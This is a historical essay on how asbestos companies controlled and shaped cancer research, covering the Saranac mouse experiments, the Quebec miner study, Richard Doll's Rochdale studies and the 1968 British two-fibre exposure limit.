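Gardner counted tumours in 9 of the 11 mice (81.8%) and reported this figure to Johns-Manville in 1943. He put the rate at six times what he usually saw in such mice, which implies a usual rate of about 14%. Some accounts say 8 of the 11 mice had tumours, presumably because they leave out the tumour that began between the lungs.

In 1993 the epidemiologist Philip Enterline questioned whether Gardner had found anything more than adenomas, which mice often develop without any exposure. Schepers replied that most of the tumours were malignant. The notes Schepers printed do not fully support either man. One mouse clearly had a cancer that had spread, and another very probably did, so Gardner saw more than adenomas. But even if both of the doubtful cases were malignant, the total would be four of the nine, fewer than half. The slides of the mice have disappeared, so nobody can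 settle the question by re-examining them.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for Gardner's result. At the 14% rate seen in mice from earlier experiments, one would expect one or two tumours in 11 mice, and the probability of nine or more is below one in a million. But that rate may not be a fair comparison, because Gardner had no control group of similar mice living in clean air at the same time. The earlier mice might have died younger, before tumours had time to grow, or staff might have examined them less carefully. Gardner had also used a strain prone to cancer.

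The selection of the 11 mice also casts doubt on the result. Gardner numbered the mice up to 19, but eight of those numbers are missing from his list. Those animals may have died early or belonged to another group. Even if all eight belonged to this group and none had a tumour, the rate would be 9 in 19, or 47%, which is still more than three times the usual rate and enough to call for a better experiment.

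Gardner thought the cancer result from the existing experiments was too weak to publish yet. He designed a new study with cancer-resistant mice and a proper control group, and asked the National Cancer Institute for $10,000 to fund it, but its committee refused in January 1944. As the podcast recounts, he had also advised the companies to leave cancer out of the report on the existing experiments. That advice from a careful scientist is the best evidence in the companies' favour, but he wanted to withhold the result only while he checked it. He died in 1946, with the report unfinished and the new experiment not begun.

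At a meeting in January 1947, the sponsors agreed to delete the references to cancer and tumours from his manuscript, according to the same podcast. Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who had reported one of the first American cases of lung cancer with asbestosis, advised the laboratory to publish the manuscript unchanged, and Schepers writes that he was puzzled by its reluctance to release the cancer results.

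A September 1948 draft still had a paragraph headed "Neoplasm". Brown circulated it to the companies, and in October Keasbey & Mattison replied that the tumour experiments were "inconclusive" and that the whole paragraph should be cut. The company also wanted all discussion of human asbestosis moved to a separate, later report. The request to cut the paragraph had some scientific basis, since Gardner also thought the experiment needed repeating. But readers of the finished paper would not learn that there was an open question about cancer.

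In the same letter, the writer singled out as significant Gardner's conclusion that only long asbestos fibres seemed to have a specific effect on the lung. But he thought a count of all asbestos particles, long and short, was a better measure of the dust than the percentage of long fibres. American hygienists did not switch to counting long fibres until the late 1960s.

The 43-page paper came out in January 1951 under the names of Arthur Vorwald, who had succeeded Gardner, and two colleagues. Schepers compared it with Gardner's text and found that it reproduced Gardner's descriptions of the animals' lungs almost word for word but did not mention the mouse tumours.

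### The experiment that Gardner wanted

The companies eventually paid for the better experiment. Schepers believes he was partly responsible. In 1949 the South African government, which was considering compensation for asbestos workers with cancer, sent him to North America to find out whether chrysotile caused it. At Saranac he came across slides of the mice and a file of 11 cancers in Quebec asbestos workers, two of them mesotheliomas. He mentioned both to the doctors at the Quebec mines, who had not heard of either. Vorwald reprimanded him for it, and when he next looked, the slides were gone. Brown asked him to withdraw a report he had written for his government, then flew to South Africa to try to get it back.

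All this comes from the recollections of one man, who had a reputation to defend and published them more than forty years later. His description of the new experiment is more specific and matters more. From 1951 the laboratory kept 179 mice in chrysotile dust at about 5 million particles per cubic foot and 181 in clean air. The Quebec Asbestos Mining Association (QAMA), which represented the mining companies, sponsored the work. After 14 months, 17 of the exposed mice (9.5%) had tumours, against 10 of the controls (5.5%). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven.

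According to the laboratory's statistician, the exposed mice had 5.7 times the tumour rate of the controls by the time all the animals had died. The final count for the controls must include their 10 early tumours, so a ratio of 5.7 would mean at least 56 exposed mice with tumours, if he calculated both ratios in the same way. The study used hundreds of animals, a cancer-resistant strain and a proper control group, so the objections to Gardner's 11 mice did not apply. The dust was at the level that ACGIH was then recommending as tolerable for workers.

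Nobody published it. Vorwald had taken the slides and records to a new post at Wayne State University, and Schepers could not check what kinds of tumour the mice had developed. He writes that he urged Vorwald to publish, and that the laboratory reported to QAMA in 1952 and 1954. The evidence for the final ratio is therefore his account of a colleague's calculation, which is weak support for a biological claim. But the lack of a published paper resulted from how the sponsors and the laboratory handled the study.

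### The Quebec miners

In 1956 QAMA commissioned the Industrial Hygiene Foundation, the industry body that later discussed ACGIH's proposed limits, to study workers employed by QAMA's members. Kenneth Smith, the medical director of Johns-Manville, and Paul Cartier, who ran the miners' clinic at Thetford, had suggested the study. The foundation's researchers used death certificates, claims on the workers' life insurance and the clinics' medical records, and delivered their report to QAMA in September 1957.

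*An Epidemiological Study of Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners* (Braun and Walmer, 1957) began with a harsh but partly correct review of the existing evidence. Many earlier writers had treated the share of autopsied asbestosis patients who had lung cancer as the risk for asbestos workers in general. The British pathologist S. R. Gloyne had found lung cancer in 17 of 121 people with asbestosis (14%), but hospitals had sent him those bodies because something about them looked unusual. At one London chest hospital, 21% of all autopsies found lung cancer.

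This objection is weaker when the comparison group was selected in the same way. Gloyne also examined 796 people with silicosis and found lung cancer in 6.9%, half the rate he found with asbestosis. Schepers notes that in Merewether's figures, from the British factory inspectorate's report for 1947, 13.2% of people who died with asbestosis had lung cancer, compared with 1.32% of those with silicosis. Even if doctors were keener to examine asbestos workers than stonemasons, that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

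Braun and Walmer also criticised Richard Doll's 1955 study of workers at Turner and Newall, a company that had tried to stop him from publishing it. They objected that Doll had included only 113 men, all with at least 20 years' service, and so had left out anyone who died of something else after a shorter career. But long service was the strength of his design, because the disease he was studying takes decades to appear.

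Their own study included miners who had worked in the industry for at least five years and were still in it in 1950. The researchers finished collecting data in 1957, so they could follow these men for at most seven years. Lung cancer takes 10 to 40 years to develop, and a man who started in 1945 would have had only about 12 years since his first exposure. Such men enlarged the study population but could contribute hardly any of the cancers that asbestos would eventually cause. If a fifth of the expected lung cancer deaths were among men with long enough exposure for asbestos to have doubled their risk, the researchers would find 12 deaths where they expected 10, a difference they could not distinguish from chance.

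The definition also excluded everyone who had retired before 1950, and there was reason to think that many of the cancers were among them. Ivan Sabourin, QAMA's lawyer, had told Schepers that he was collecting cases of lung cancer in former employees because the workers had begun to ask for compensation. He had carried the first 11 to Saranac himself between 1944 and 1946. By 1958, Schepers writes, the laboratory had more than 70. Researchers could not have calculated a death rate from these cases, because nobody had counted the former miners, but they would have known where to look. Braun and Walmer thank Sabourin in their foreword for his help with contacts and travel, but Schepers thinks he probably never told them about the cases.

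Braun and Walmer were probably also unaware of the Saranac mouse experiment. In 1941 the German researchers Martin Nordmann and Adolf Sorge had reported lung cancers in mice that breathed asbestos. *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung*, an American editorial from 1949, gave the rate as 20% of the surviving animals and noted that the cancers were squamous cell, a different type from those mice develop spontaneously. Braun and Walmer dismissed the German experiment, writing that it was said to have produced cancer in about a dozen mice and that no other investigator had duplicated it. Their report was for QAMA, which had paid for the Saranac experiment on 360 mice and, if Schepers is right, had received strongly positive results three years earlier. Anyone weighing the German result in 1957 needed to know about the Saranac tumours, though these may have been of a different type, and QAMA could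 have supplied the data.

Braun published a version of the study in 1958 with T. David Truan, the foundation's statistician. They concluded that the miners did not have a significantly higher death rate from lung cancer than comparable people outside the industry. Critics have reported that the unpublished report also linked lung cancer to asbestosis among the miners, and that the journal version left this finding out. The published literature review is shorter. *Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners* lists 92 references, while the 1957 report cites works numbered above 200. Journals often require such cuts, which are far less serious than omitting a result would be, and the shorter list still includes Merewether, Nordmann and Sorge.

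According to Baur and Frank's *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* (2021), the physician David Egilman and his colleagues later examined QAMA's published and unpublished studies and accused the researchers of manipulating data to make chrysotile look harmless. Braun and Truan's main conclusion can be explained without manipulation, because their study followed its subjects so briefly that even honest researchers would probably have missed a moderate excess of lung cancer.

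### The letters in court

Critics suspected the companies before any outsider had seen their letters. *Winning the Battle but Losing the War* (1974), an article in an American health bulletin, argued that the industry's scientific strategy was to minimise the problem and shift the blame. The article inferred this from half a century of published medical research, and lawsuits later supplied direct evidence.

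In 1973, a federal appeals court ruled in the case of Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, that manufacturers were liable for failing to warn users about asbestos. Thousands of similar claims followed. The companies commonly answered that they could not have warned of dangers nobody knew about at the time, so juries had to decide what executives had known and when. American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other before trial. In 1977, lawyers obtained Simpson's correspondence from Raybestos-Manhattan, including letters from 1933 to 1943 that he had kept in a file marked "DUST". Gardner's notes on the mice also passed through the courts, and a judge entrusted the originals to Schepers.

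Lawyers searched these archives to win cases, so the documents that became famous are the damaging ones. Some copies still have exhibit stamps, including a plaintiff's on Keasbey & Mattison's letter and a defendant's on Lanza's published paper. A letter in one company's files also does not prove what another company knew. In 1990 Whitman Knapp, a federal judge in New York, had to consider whether plaintiffs could use documents that came from outside a defendant's files but might have come to its attention (*In Re Southern & Eastern District Asbestos Litigation*).

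Some of the evidence is testimony, which is weaker than the letters. The law firm Baron & Budd quotes Charles Roemer, a former employee of the manufacturer Unarco, on a meeting in the early 1940s with Vandiver Brown and his brother Lewis, the president of Johns-Manville. Roemer said he asked whether the company would let sick men work until they dropped dead, and one of the Browns replied, "Yes. We save a lot of money that way." He testified in 1984, about forty years after the meeting, and the quotation does not identify the brother who replied.

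The documents leave little doubt that the companies controlled publication of the Saranac results. The companies owned the results, read drafts before publication and asked for the passage on cancer to be removed, and the published paper did not mention the tumours. How far the executives understood the danger and what effect their actions had are separate questions. In *The Silence*, Lilienfeld (1991) concluded that the industry and many of its insurers developed and then suppressed evidence on cancer, and that as a result companies exposed millions of workers and hundreds of thousands died. The letters support the conclusion about suppression much better than the conclusion about its effects.

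The second half is hard to sustain because much of the cancer evidence was already public. American and British doctors had reported lung cancer in people with asbestosis from the mid-1930s, and the American Medical Association's journal listed asbestos among known or suspected causes of occupational cancer in 1944 and 1949. Lemen and Landrigan note that by 1952 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* reported respiratory cancers in workers who inhaled asbestos dust. ACGIH kept its limit at 5 mppcf throughout. Its committee's leading toxicologist could doubt a tenfold excess of lung cancer in humans, so results from 11 mice without controls would hardly have changed the committee's mind.

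The unpublished experiment of the early 1950s might have had more effect. Stokinger took cancers in animals seriously as a warning for humans, and he would have found it awkward to dismiss a controlled study of 360 mice at exactly the concentration his committee recommended, though he might still have done so.

Workers, as well as regulators, could have used the information. In a 1949 memorandum quoted in the podcast, Kenneth Smith recommended that Johns-Manville not tell workers when their X-rays showed early asbestosis, so that each man could "live and work in peace" and the company could go on benefiting from his experience. If these men had been told, some would have left dusty jobs, and their disease would probably have progressed more slowly, even without action by any committee.

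## The Rochdale lung cancer studies

In 1953 Turner and Newall, Britain's largest asbestos company, opened its workers' records to Richard Doll, an outside scientist who had already helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer. The company then tried to stop him from publishing the results. In a 1955 paper, Doll reported a large excess of lung cancer among long-serving workers at Turner Brothers Asbestos, the group's textile factory in Rochdale, in northern England. His results also suggested that the risk was falling as the factory became less dusty. Other scientists cited the excess as evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer, while the company came to rely on the suggestion that the risk was falling.

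### Eleven deaths where one was expected

Doll had wanted to do such a study since 1948. *An Epidemiologist at Work* (Beckett 2002), a guide to Doll's private papers, describes letters from that year in which he doubted the existing evidence and said he needed a defined group of people whose lung cancer deaths he could compare with the number expected from general death rates. The medical officer of Cape Asbestos, a rival company, tried to help him but found the company's records "exceedingly scrappy". In April 1953 John Knox, the chief medical officer at Rochdale, wrote to offer Doll his own data, admitting that his "statistical ability is nil".

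Knox had permission to consult a statistician. *A study of lung cancer mortality in asbestos workers* (Greenberg, 1999) reports that the company's own analyses had been reassuring. The directors may well have expected Doll to confirm them.

Doll (1955), in *Mortality from Lung Cancer in Asbestos Workers*, followed 113 men with 20 or more years in jobs that could expose them to asbestos. Klebe, Leigh and colleagues (2019), in *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, restate his results as 39 deaths, compared with 15.4 expected, including 11 from lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected. Lung cancer therefore accounted for about 10 of the 24 extra deaths. The others, more than half, were from lung and heart diseases in men with asbestosis.

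Doll calculated the expected deaths by counting man-years and applying the death rates of the whole male population. A man contributes one man-year for each year the researcher follows him, and he moves into older age groups as he ages. For each age group, the researcher multiplies the man-years by the national death rate at that age, then adds up the results. If 50 men each spend five years in their late fifties, they contribute 250 man-years, and a national rate of 2 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 men a year gives 0.5 expected deaths. Researchers had usually judged risk from the group as it was at the start, which left much of the information unused. Donald Acheson, whom Beckett quotes, considered Doll's explanation of the method one of the first and simplest in print.

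Doll put the risk of lung cancer at about ten times that of the general population. The 11 deaths observed were nearly 14 times the 0.8 expected, but the ratio is imprecise because the expected number is so small. The excess was still far too large to be due to chance, which Stokinger had suggested as a possible explanation.

A better objection is that Doll had no smoking histories for the 113 men. He later called this an oversight, according to Schachtman Law's *The Last Squirmish Between Irving Selikoff and Sir Richard Doll*, a lawyer's blog post. But more than half of British men smoked, and the national death rates included their deaths. Even if all 113 men smoked and non-smokers never developed lung cancer, the men's rate would be less than double the national rate, unless they smoked much more heavily than other smokers.

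All 11 men with lung cancer also had asbestosis, but this was weak evidence that asbestos caused cancer only by first scarring the lungs. If cancer did depend on scarring, a limit that prevented asbestosis would prevent the cancer too. Merewether had found asbestosis in 81% of workers with at least 20 years in the industry. If the same share of Doll's men had asbestosis and it had no connection with cancer, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all 11 men with cancer had it. Klebe and colleagues conclude from later research that asbestos can cause lung cancer without asbestosis, though some researchers still disagree.

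### The attempt to stop publication

The board had approved Knox's approach to Doll but did not want the results published. It first refused to let Knox appear as an author, because his name would link the study to Rochdale. On 8 June 1954 Doll sent Knox a formal letter to show his employers, which said that researchers everywhere must have access to any positive findings about the cause of cancer. In a private note sent with it, Doll invited Knox to return the letter if he thought the wording unfortunate. Doll added that he was sending the paper to the *British Journal of Industrial Medicine* in the meantime.

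In July the board had a barrister draft a letter calling publication "wholly premature and undesirable". It never sent the letter and relied on Knox to persuade Doll instead. A director also visited the journal's editor, Richard Schilling, and asked him to suppress the paper, but Schilling refused. Schilling described the visit under oath in 1994, forty years later, but the draft letter supports his account of what the board wanted.

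Doll's decision to publish the Rochdale figures looks even better because he could have followed an earlier example and withheld them. In *Cohort studies*, his history of this kind of research, Doll credits his superior, Austin Bradford Hill, with first using the method to study a workplace hazard. Doll writes that Hill found 16 deaths from lung cancer among workers at a nickel refinery, where national rates predicted one. Hill did not publish the study at the time because the local nickel industry had requested it for its own information.

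The paper appeared in April 1955 under his name alone, and neither the title nor the text identified the company or the town. Greenberg argues that the industry overestimated the harm publication would do, since Britain took another 20 years to pass rules aimed specifically at lung cancer from asbestos, and 25 years to offer even limited compensation for it.

### The changed conclusion

Doll rewrote the end of the paper more than once. In an early draft, he concluded that there were "insufficient data" to tell whether better conditions had eliminated the risk. In the published version, he wrote that lung cancer "was a specific industrial hazard", in the past tense, and that the risk had progressively fallen as men spent fewer years in "the old dusty conditions".

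Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, reports that critics have suggested Doll made these changes under pressure from the company. The most suggestive evidence is a letter Doll sent to Schilling in December 1954. He asked the journal to hold the paper until April so that the firm could show whether it genuinely wanted more research, and added by hand, "Unless I offer them quid pro quo, we may never find out."

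The concession Doll mentions in the letter is a delay in publication. He may have considered the milder ending part of the same bargain, but it could also have been an ordinary response to peer review. One of the journal's referees had complained that the paper gave no data showing that the risk had decreased, which implies that the version the referee read already claimed a decrease. Schilling passed on the referees' comments in July, five months before the handwritten note, and Beckett finds that Doll took up a referee's suggestion and looked for the missing comparison. Doll clearly wanted to keep the company's cooperation, but the surviving papers do not show that he altered a finding to do so.

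The early draft nevertheless reflected more accurately what the data could show. The dust regulations took effect in 1932. A man with 20 years of service by 1953, when Knox offered his data, had to have started by 1933, so hardly any of the 113 had worked only under the new rules.

The comparison Doll added could not make up for this, because men with fewer years in the old conditions had also started more recently. By 1953, a man who joined the factory in 1913 would have spent about 20 years in the old dust, and 40 years would have passed since he first breathed it. For a man who joined in 1930, the figures would be about 3 and 23. Because lung cancer is so slow to appear, the second man would probably have had a lower risk by then even if the factory had never improved. The lighter exposure may well have lowered his risk too, but in 1955 nobody could tell how much of the difference was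 due to less dust and how much to less time since first exposure.

### Two readings

The American physician Irving Selikoff (1964) cites Doll as having concluded that lung cancer was a specific hazard for heavily exposed asbestos workers. He also cites figures from the British factory inspectorate, which recorded 365 deaths with asbestosis between 1924 and 1955. Of these, 65 (17.8%) also involved lung cancer or cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

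The second reading was that asbestos had caused lung cancer in the past, in factories that had since changed. This was plausible because a change of process had apparently ended another occupational cancer. The nickel refinery Hill studied had changed its process in 1923, before anyone suspected a hazard, and he found no nasal cancer in any man who started work there afterwards. Better ventilation might do the same for lung cancer in asbestos factories.

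The company invited Doll back, and this time it allowed Knox to be an author. Knox, Doll and the statistician I. D. Hill, who was Austin Bradford Hill's son, published an update in 1965. They wrote that it was possible that "the specific occupational hazards to life have been completely eliminated", but said in the same sentence that they could not yet assert this with confidence and that more observations were needed. A 1968 update gave grounds for believing that the lung cancer hazard had been "largely eliminated", though it too said there were not enough data to estimate any remaining risk.

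Both statements were carefully worded, and a scientist who read the whole sentence would not have been misled. But Tweedale writes that it was the first half that appealed to the company. At an important asbestos conference in New York in 1964, which Doll did not attend, the company's doctors and engineers had already used the analysis to present asbestos textiles as an industry that was leaving its dangers behind.

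In 1971 Hilton Lewinsohn, a doctor at Turner and Newall, visited Selikoff and reported back that he was still very critical of Doll's work. Selikoff thought the men had shown little cancer because the researchers had not followed them for long enough, and that the cancers would take at least 30 years to become obvious. Anyone who had worked only under the regulations had joined the factory in 1933 or later, and so had been there for at most 29 years by the end of 1961.

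The study was also small. By 1961 only 198 men had worked at the factory for 20 years or more, including those from the dusty years, and the researchers had not traced everyone. With so few men, even a doubled risk could have looked like chance, so the lack of a clear excess among men who started later was weak evidence that the hazard had gone.

Lewinsohn also told Selikoff about several mesotheliomas at Rochdale that the published studies had left out. These cases mattered because the 1965 paper had referred to all occupational hazards to life, not only lung cancer. They would not have contradicted the paper's claim if all the affected workers had started before 1933, but readers needed to know about them to judge it. Bill Kerns, who succeeded Knox as the company's medical officer, resigned in 1965. According to Tweedale, Kerns was "appalled" by the dust in the factories, including Rochdale,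 and the company had refused to let him publish mesothelioma cases.

The factory may also have been dustier than the studies suggested. The 1968 paper reported no dust levels above 8 f/ml, but company records later disclosed in litigation contain much higher readings. The discrepancy matters beyond this factory because British hygienists also used its data to set an exposure limit.

### Workers who started after the regulations

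In 1972 the company asked Doll to continue the work, and Julian Peto, a statistician who joined his Oxford unit in 1974, gradually took it over. Another eight and a half years of observation changed the result. *A mortality study among workers in an English asbestos factory*, which Peto, Doll and colleagues published in 1977, covered 963 workers who were first exposed in 1933 or later. Thirty-one of them died of lung cancer, compared with 19.3 expected from national rates.

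An excess this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Smoking is harder to rule out than in 1955, because the researchers still did not know how much former employees had smoked, and a workforce of unusually heavy smokers could account for some of a 60% excess. The figure probably understates the long-term risk, though, because asbestos causes few cancers in the first 20 years after exposure. Any of those years that the study covered added to the expected deaths but hardly to the excess.

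Peto, Doll and colleagues also stressed that these workers had much less asbestos disease than those who had started before 1933. The regulations, or the changes that came with them, had probably done a lot of good, but they had not eliminated the hazard. The excess emerged with longer observation, as Selikoff had predicted.

The company looked for another cause of the mesotheliomas. The Rochdale factory used mainly chrysotile, which the industry did not accept as a cause of the disease. In the early 1960s the company had blamed crocidolite and denied using any in its Rochdale products. Tweedale writes that as Peto began to suspect chrysotile, the company started to find evidence that it had used small quantities of crocidolite there until the 1960s. This may have been true, and if so, the Rochdale cases are poor evidence about pure chrysotile and the company's earlier denial was false.

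Peto, Doll and four colleagues published another large analysis in 1985, which related deaths at the factory to measurements of its dust. According to Tweedale, it assessed the risks as very low. Doll and Peto also wrote a report that year for the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator. It reviewed the research on asbestos and health, mostly from industry studies. Only three paragraphs of its 64 pages covered other parts of the industry, such as insulation.

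The company had less reassuring information of its own. Peter Elmes, a respiratory physician it had hired as a consultant, told it confidentially in the 1980s that the Rochdale factory was dirty, with antiquated technology and several hazardous processes. In 1984 Donald Robinson, a foreman on a chrysotile process there, died of mesothelioma. He was born in 1942, ten years after the regulations took effect, so he could not have worked in the old dusty conditions. One death does not establish a rate, but it is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the hazard had possibly disappeared before he started work.

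### Doll and the company

After Doll's defiance in 1955, the company gained more control over what he and Peto could publish. Tweedale, who worked from the company's archive, reports that both men agreed in the 1970s to publish only with its approval. Peto presented early results at an American conference in 1976 anyway, and the *Sunday Times* reported the excess of lung cancer in a headline in January 1977. The next day Doll issued a press statement denying that his department had cast doubt on British safety standards. He apologised to the company and promised that nobody would use the data publicly without its consent. In the 1980s the directors insisted on approving even what the researchers sent to the government.

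This control did not amount to a veto in practice. The 1977 paper reported the excess, and Peto rejected some of the changes the company wanted to his 1978 paper on the British limit and accepted others. Still, a scientist who needs one company's records to continue a study has a reason to keep that company content, even if it never threatens him.

In July 1982 a television documentary, *Alice – A Fight for Life*, followed a woman of 47 who was dying of mesothelioma after working for a few months at a Cape factory. Its second part criticised Turner and Newall. In August Doll travelled to Rochdale to reassure the workers. He told them that someone who spent a whole working life at the factory had a 2½% risk of dying from an asbestos disease, and called this "a pretty outside chance". A worker who died of such a disease would lose about ten years of life. Doll averaged that loss over the 40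 workers who shared the risk, which gave three months each.

The three-month average loss is calculated correctly, but no worker would lose three months. Of 1,000 lifelong employees, 25 would lose about ten years each and the other 975 would lose nothing. The average is useful for comparing hazards across a population, but much less useful to a weaver deciding whether to stay in the job.

Doll also told the workers that they could reduce their risk more by giving up smoking than the management could by eliminating asbestos. This was probably right about a smoker's overall risk of lung cancer. Klebe and colleagues cite a study of North American insulation workers. Among men without asbestosis on their X-rays, lung cancer death rates were 3.6 times as high in insulators who did not smoke as in non-smokers who had not worked with asbestos. They were 10.3 times as high in smokers who had not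 worked with asbestos, and 14.4 times as high in insulators who smoked. But smoking does not cause mesothelioma, so quitting would not reduce the risk of that disease, and the advice could not help workers who had never smoked.

Turner and Newall later gave £50,000 to Green College, Oxford, of which Doll was the first head. Doll wrote to thank the managing director in September 1985, three months after agreeing to meet the company's lawyers about its difficulties in the United States. When he was questioned in an American lawsuit in 2000, he said the money had come "quite out of the blue" in recognition of his work.

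The gift cannot explain the wording of papers that Doll had published 17 to 30 years earlier, and there is independent evidence that he held his views sincerely. In a private letter of May 1977, which Beckett quotes, Doll complained to an American colleague that a conference transcript recorded him as calling for a ban on asbestos, when he had meant only crocidolite. He found this embarrassing at a time when the industry was under "quite unjustifiable attack". His affidavit of August 1986, a year after the gift, is harder to defend. Tweedale reports that Doll stated in it that Turner and Newall had always given him cooperation and assistance. Doll did not mention that the company had tried to suppress his most important paper on asbestos.

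Tweedale asked Doll in 1998 whether stronger warnings might have saved lives. Doll replied that this was much easier to say in retrospect. He wrote that no one in the 1950s and 1960s had thought the cancer risk "likely to be proportional to dose down to trivial levels", and that people at the time had not considered the warnings too weak.

This is a reasonable defence of how people thought about low doses in 1955, when many scientists assumed a threshold existed. It is less convincing for the later updates, whose main weakness was the short time since exposure. Doll had understood that problem when he wrote the cautious ending of his early draft. "No one" is also too strong for the end of the 1960s. Doll chaired government inquiries into asbestos in 1968 and 1971, which concluded that "no amount of exposure is completely free from risk". The government did not release the inquiries' reports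 until 1975.

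## The British two-fibre standard of 1968

In 1968, the British Occupational Hygiene Society (BOHS) proposed a limit of 2 f/ml for chrysotile. Unlike the American limit of 5 mppcf, the British one came with an estimate of the harm it would permit. BOHS expected about 1% of workers exposed at the limit for a whole working life to develop asbestosis. The estimate did not include cancer, and later work on the factory it was based on suggested that it was too low even for asbestosis.

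Tweedale describes BOHS as an unofficial and self-appointed body, made up mostly of industry physicians and scientists. Its unofficial status was not so unusual, because British factory inspectors had until then used the limits of ACGIH, another professional body. It matters more that BOHS relied on records from Turner and Newall's Rochdale factory, because the company that supplied the evidence for the limit would also have to obey it.

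### How 100 fibre-years became 2 f/ml

The BOHS committee began by defining illness as the earliest sign of asbestosis that a doctor could detect, fine crackling sounds at the base of the lungs. This was cautious, since a limit that prevented the first sign should also prevent disabling disease. But the count depended on how well the examining doctor heard the crackles, and a doctor who missed half of the affected men would make the dust look half as dangerous.

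The committee then needed each man's exposure in fibre-years. A hypothetical man who spent 8 years at 6 f/ml and 12 years in a less dusty job at 3 f/ml would have accumulated 48 + 36 = 84 fibre-years. The company could look up how long each man had worked in each job, but Tweedale writes that no reliable dust measurements existed before the 1960s, so the figures for the men's earlier careers could only be estimates.

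The committee concluded from these records that a cumulative exposure of 100 fibre-years carried a risk of about 1%. It assumed a working life of fifty years and divided 100 by 50 to get 2 f/ml.

The most important assumption comes from measuring dose in fibre-years, which treats 5 f/ml for 20 years and 2 f/ml for 50 years as equal because both come to 100. But if fibres stay in the lungs and go on damaging them, the man who works for 50 years is worse off. When he retires, his fibres have been in his lungs for an average of 25 years, compared with 10 years for the man who retires after 20. If harm is proportional to the number of fibres multiplied by the time they stay, he has suffered two and a half times as much. He would have to work at 0.8 f/ml to suffer no more than the other man.

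The table shows how the limit would change if one part of the calculation were different. The error sizes are invented, and the row on missed cases assumes that risk is proportional to dose.

| Change to the calculation | Limit for a 1% risk (f/ml) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Working life of 30 years instead of 50 | 3.3 |
| Past dust was twice as high as estimated | 4 |
| Doctors missed half of the affected men | 1 |
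| Fibres stay and go on doing harm, and the men studied had worked for 20 years | 0.8 |

Better records or a second doctor could have reduced some of these errors. But nobody could have observed the effects of fifty years at a low dust level, because the first British dust regulations had been in force for only 36 years. The committee had to infer those effects from shorter, heavier exposures.

The number of men was also small for estimating a risk of 1%. Even if all 198 of the factory's long-serving men in 1961 had accumulated 100 fibre-years, a 1% risk would mean two cases, which is compatible with a true risk between about 0.1% and 3.6%. Like Merewether's in 1930, the survey also appears to have covered only men still employed, and so would have missed those who had left because they were ill.

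The committee knew about the cancer problem when it left cancer out, since Doll had reported an excess of lung cancer at this same factory thirteen years earlier. But his 1968 update suggested that the hazard had largely gone. If the committee believed this, it could reasonably have concluded that it had no cancer risk to include in its calculation, but not that a limit based on crackles in the lungs would protect anyone from cancer.

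### The limit in force

The British government adopted the figure within a year. Before 1969, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, the Factory Inspectorate had published ACGIH's value as general guidance. This was equivalent to 177 particles per cubic centimetre. The minister said it could not be expressed as a number of fibres, but the usual tables convert it to about 30 f/ml, which would make the new limit fifteen times stricter.

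The 2 f/ml limit appeared in published guidance on interpreting the Asbestos Regulations 1969, and inspectors used it to judge whether a factory complied. The government set a lower limit of 0.2 f/ml for crocidolite. It applied the 2 f/ml limit to amosite and anthophyllite as well as chrysotile, although the evidence came from a factory that used mainly chrysotile. The US Navy had likewise applied evidence on chrysotile to amosite in its wartime survey.

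In 1976 the government added a requirement to reduce exposure to all types of asbestos to the minimum reasonably practicable, so meeting the numerical limit was no longer enough. According to a further written answer in Hansard (1979), inspectors applied the chrysotile limit to the average dust level over four hours, with a separate ceiling of 12 f/ml for any ten-minute period. A worker could therefore spend 40 minutes at 12 f/ml without exceeding the average limit if he breathed clean air for the other 200 minutes.

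Conditions at Rochdale may have been far worse than this. Turner and Newall's managers later said that average dust levels in some jobs there were as high as 26 f/ml in 1972. They had a reason to make old conditions sound bad, because heavy past exposure would explain why workers were dying and make the current limit look safe. But if they were right, some workers were exposed to thirteen times the official limit three years after it came in.

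Greenberg (2004), in *The British approach to asbestos standard setting*, compared published accounts of the British limits with archives from industry and government. He concluded that each limit Britain accepted conformed to what factories could achieve at reasonable cost. The BOHS calculation started from medical records, and if the managers' figure for 1972 is right, parts of the factory that supplied them were still far from meeting the limit that year. Greenberg's conclusion therefore does not mean that BOHS worked backwards from an achievable number. But someone had to choose the 1% risk, and a committee drawn mostly from industry would have known what different choices would cost.

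### More asbestosis at Rochdale

A later analysis of asbestosis among the Rochdale men dropped the assumption that only the total dose matters. It allowed for the lungs clearing dust over time, and treated the fibre-years method as a special case. Nobody knew how quickly lungs clear dust, so the researchers could give only a range, 0.3 to 1.1 f/ml, for the dust level that would keep "possible asbestosis" to 1% of men after 40 years.

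Over 40 years, these levels come to 44 and 12 fibre-years. The 1968 committee had put the 1% risk at 100 fibre-years, so on this analysis it had overestimated the tolerable dose by a factor of two to eight. The comparison is inexact because "possible asbestosis" may not be the same as crackles in the lungs, and a doctor using a broader definition will find more disease. The new analysis also relied on extrapolation from men who had breathed more dust than the limit allowed. The researchers accepted that nobody could yet assess the effect of the limit with any certainty, but still advised reducing dust as far as possible.

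### Peto's estimate

In 1976, a scandal over disease among workers at Cape's factory in Hebden Bridge, Yorkshire, forced the government to open a public inquiry. The inquiry, officially the Advisory Committee on Asbestos but better known as the Simpson Committee, began its hearings in the summer of 1977. Tweedale writes that Turner and Newall planned to present Doll's three Rochdale papers as proof that cancer was a thing of the past, but became apprehensive when Julian Peto agreed to bring the committee up to date.

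Most of what he said pleased the company. He told the hearing that the company had been unfairly attacked. When he said that many people had certificates of asbestosis they did not deserve, members of the audience shouted "nonsense". He also said, "I think it's sensible to take the risk of killing a few people". His statistics were less welcome to the company, because they showed an excess of lung cancer at Rochdale and suggested that chrysotile could cause mesothelioma.

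Peto published a version of this evidence in the *Lancet* in 1978. He argued that earlier studies, including the BOHS analysis, might have underestimated the risks of low dust levels. Accurate data on exposures below 2 f/ml were unlikely to be available in the foreseeable future, so he proposed that regulators provisionally assume that extra cancer deaths are roughly proportional to the dust level. On this assumption, about 10% of men who worked with asbestos for fifty years at 2 f/ml might eventually die of asbestos disease.

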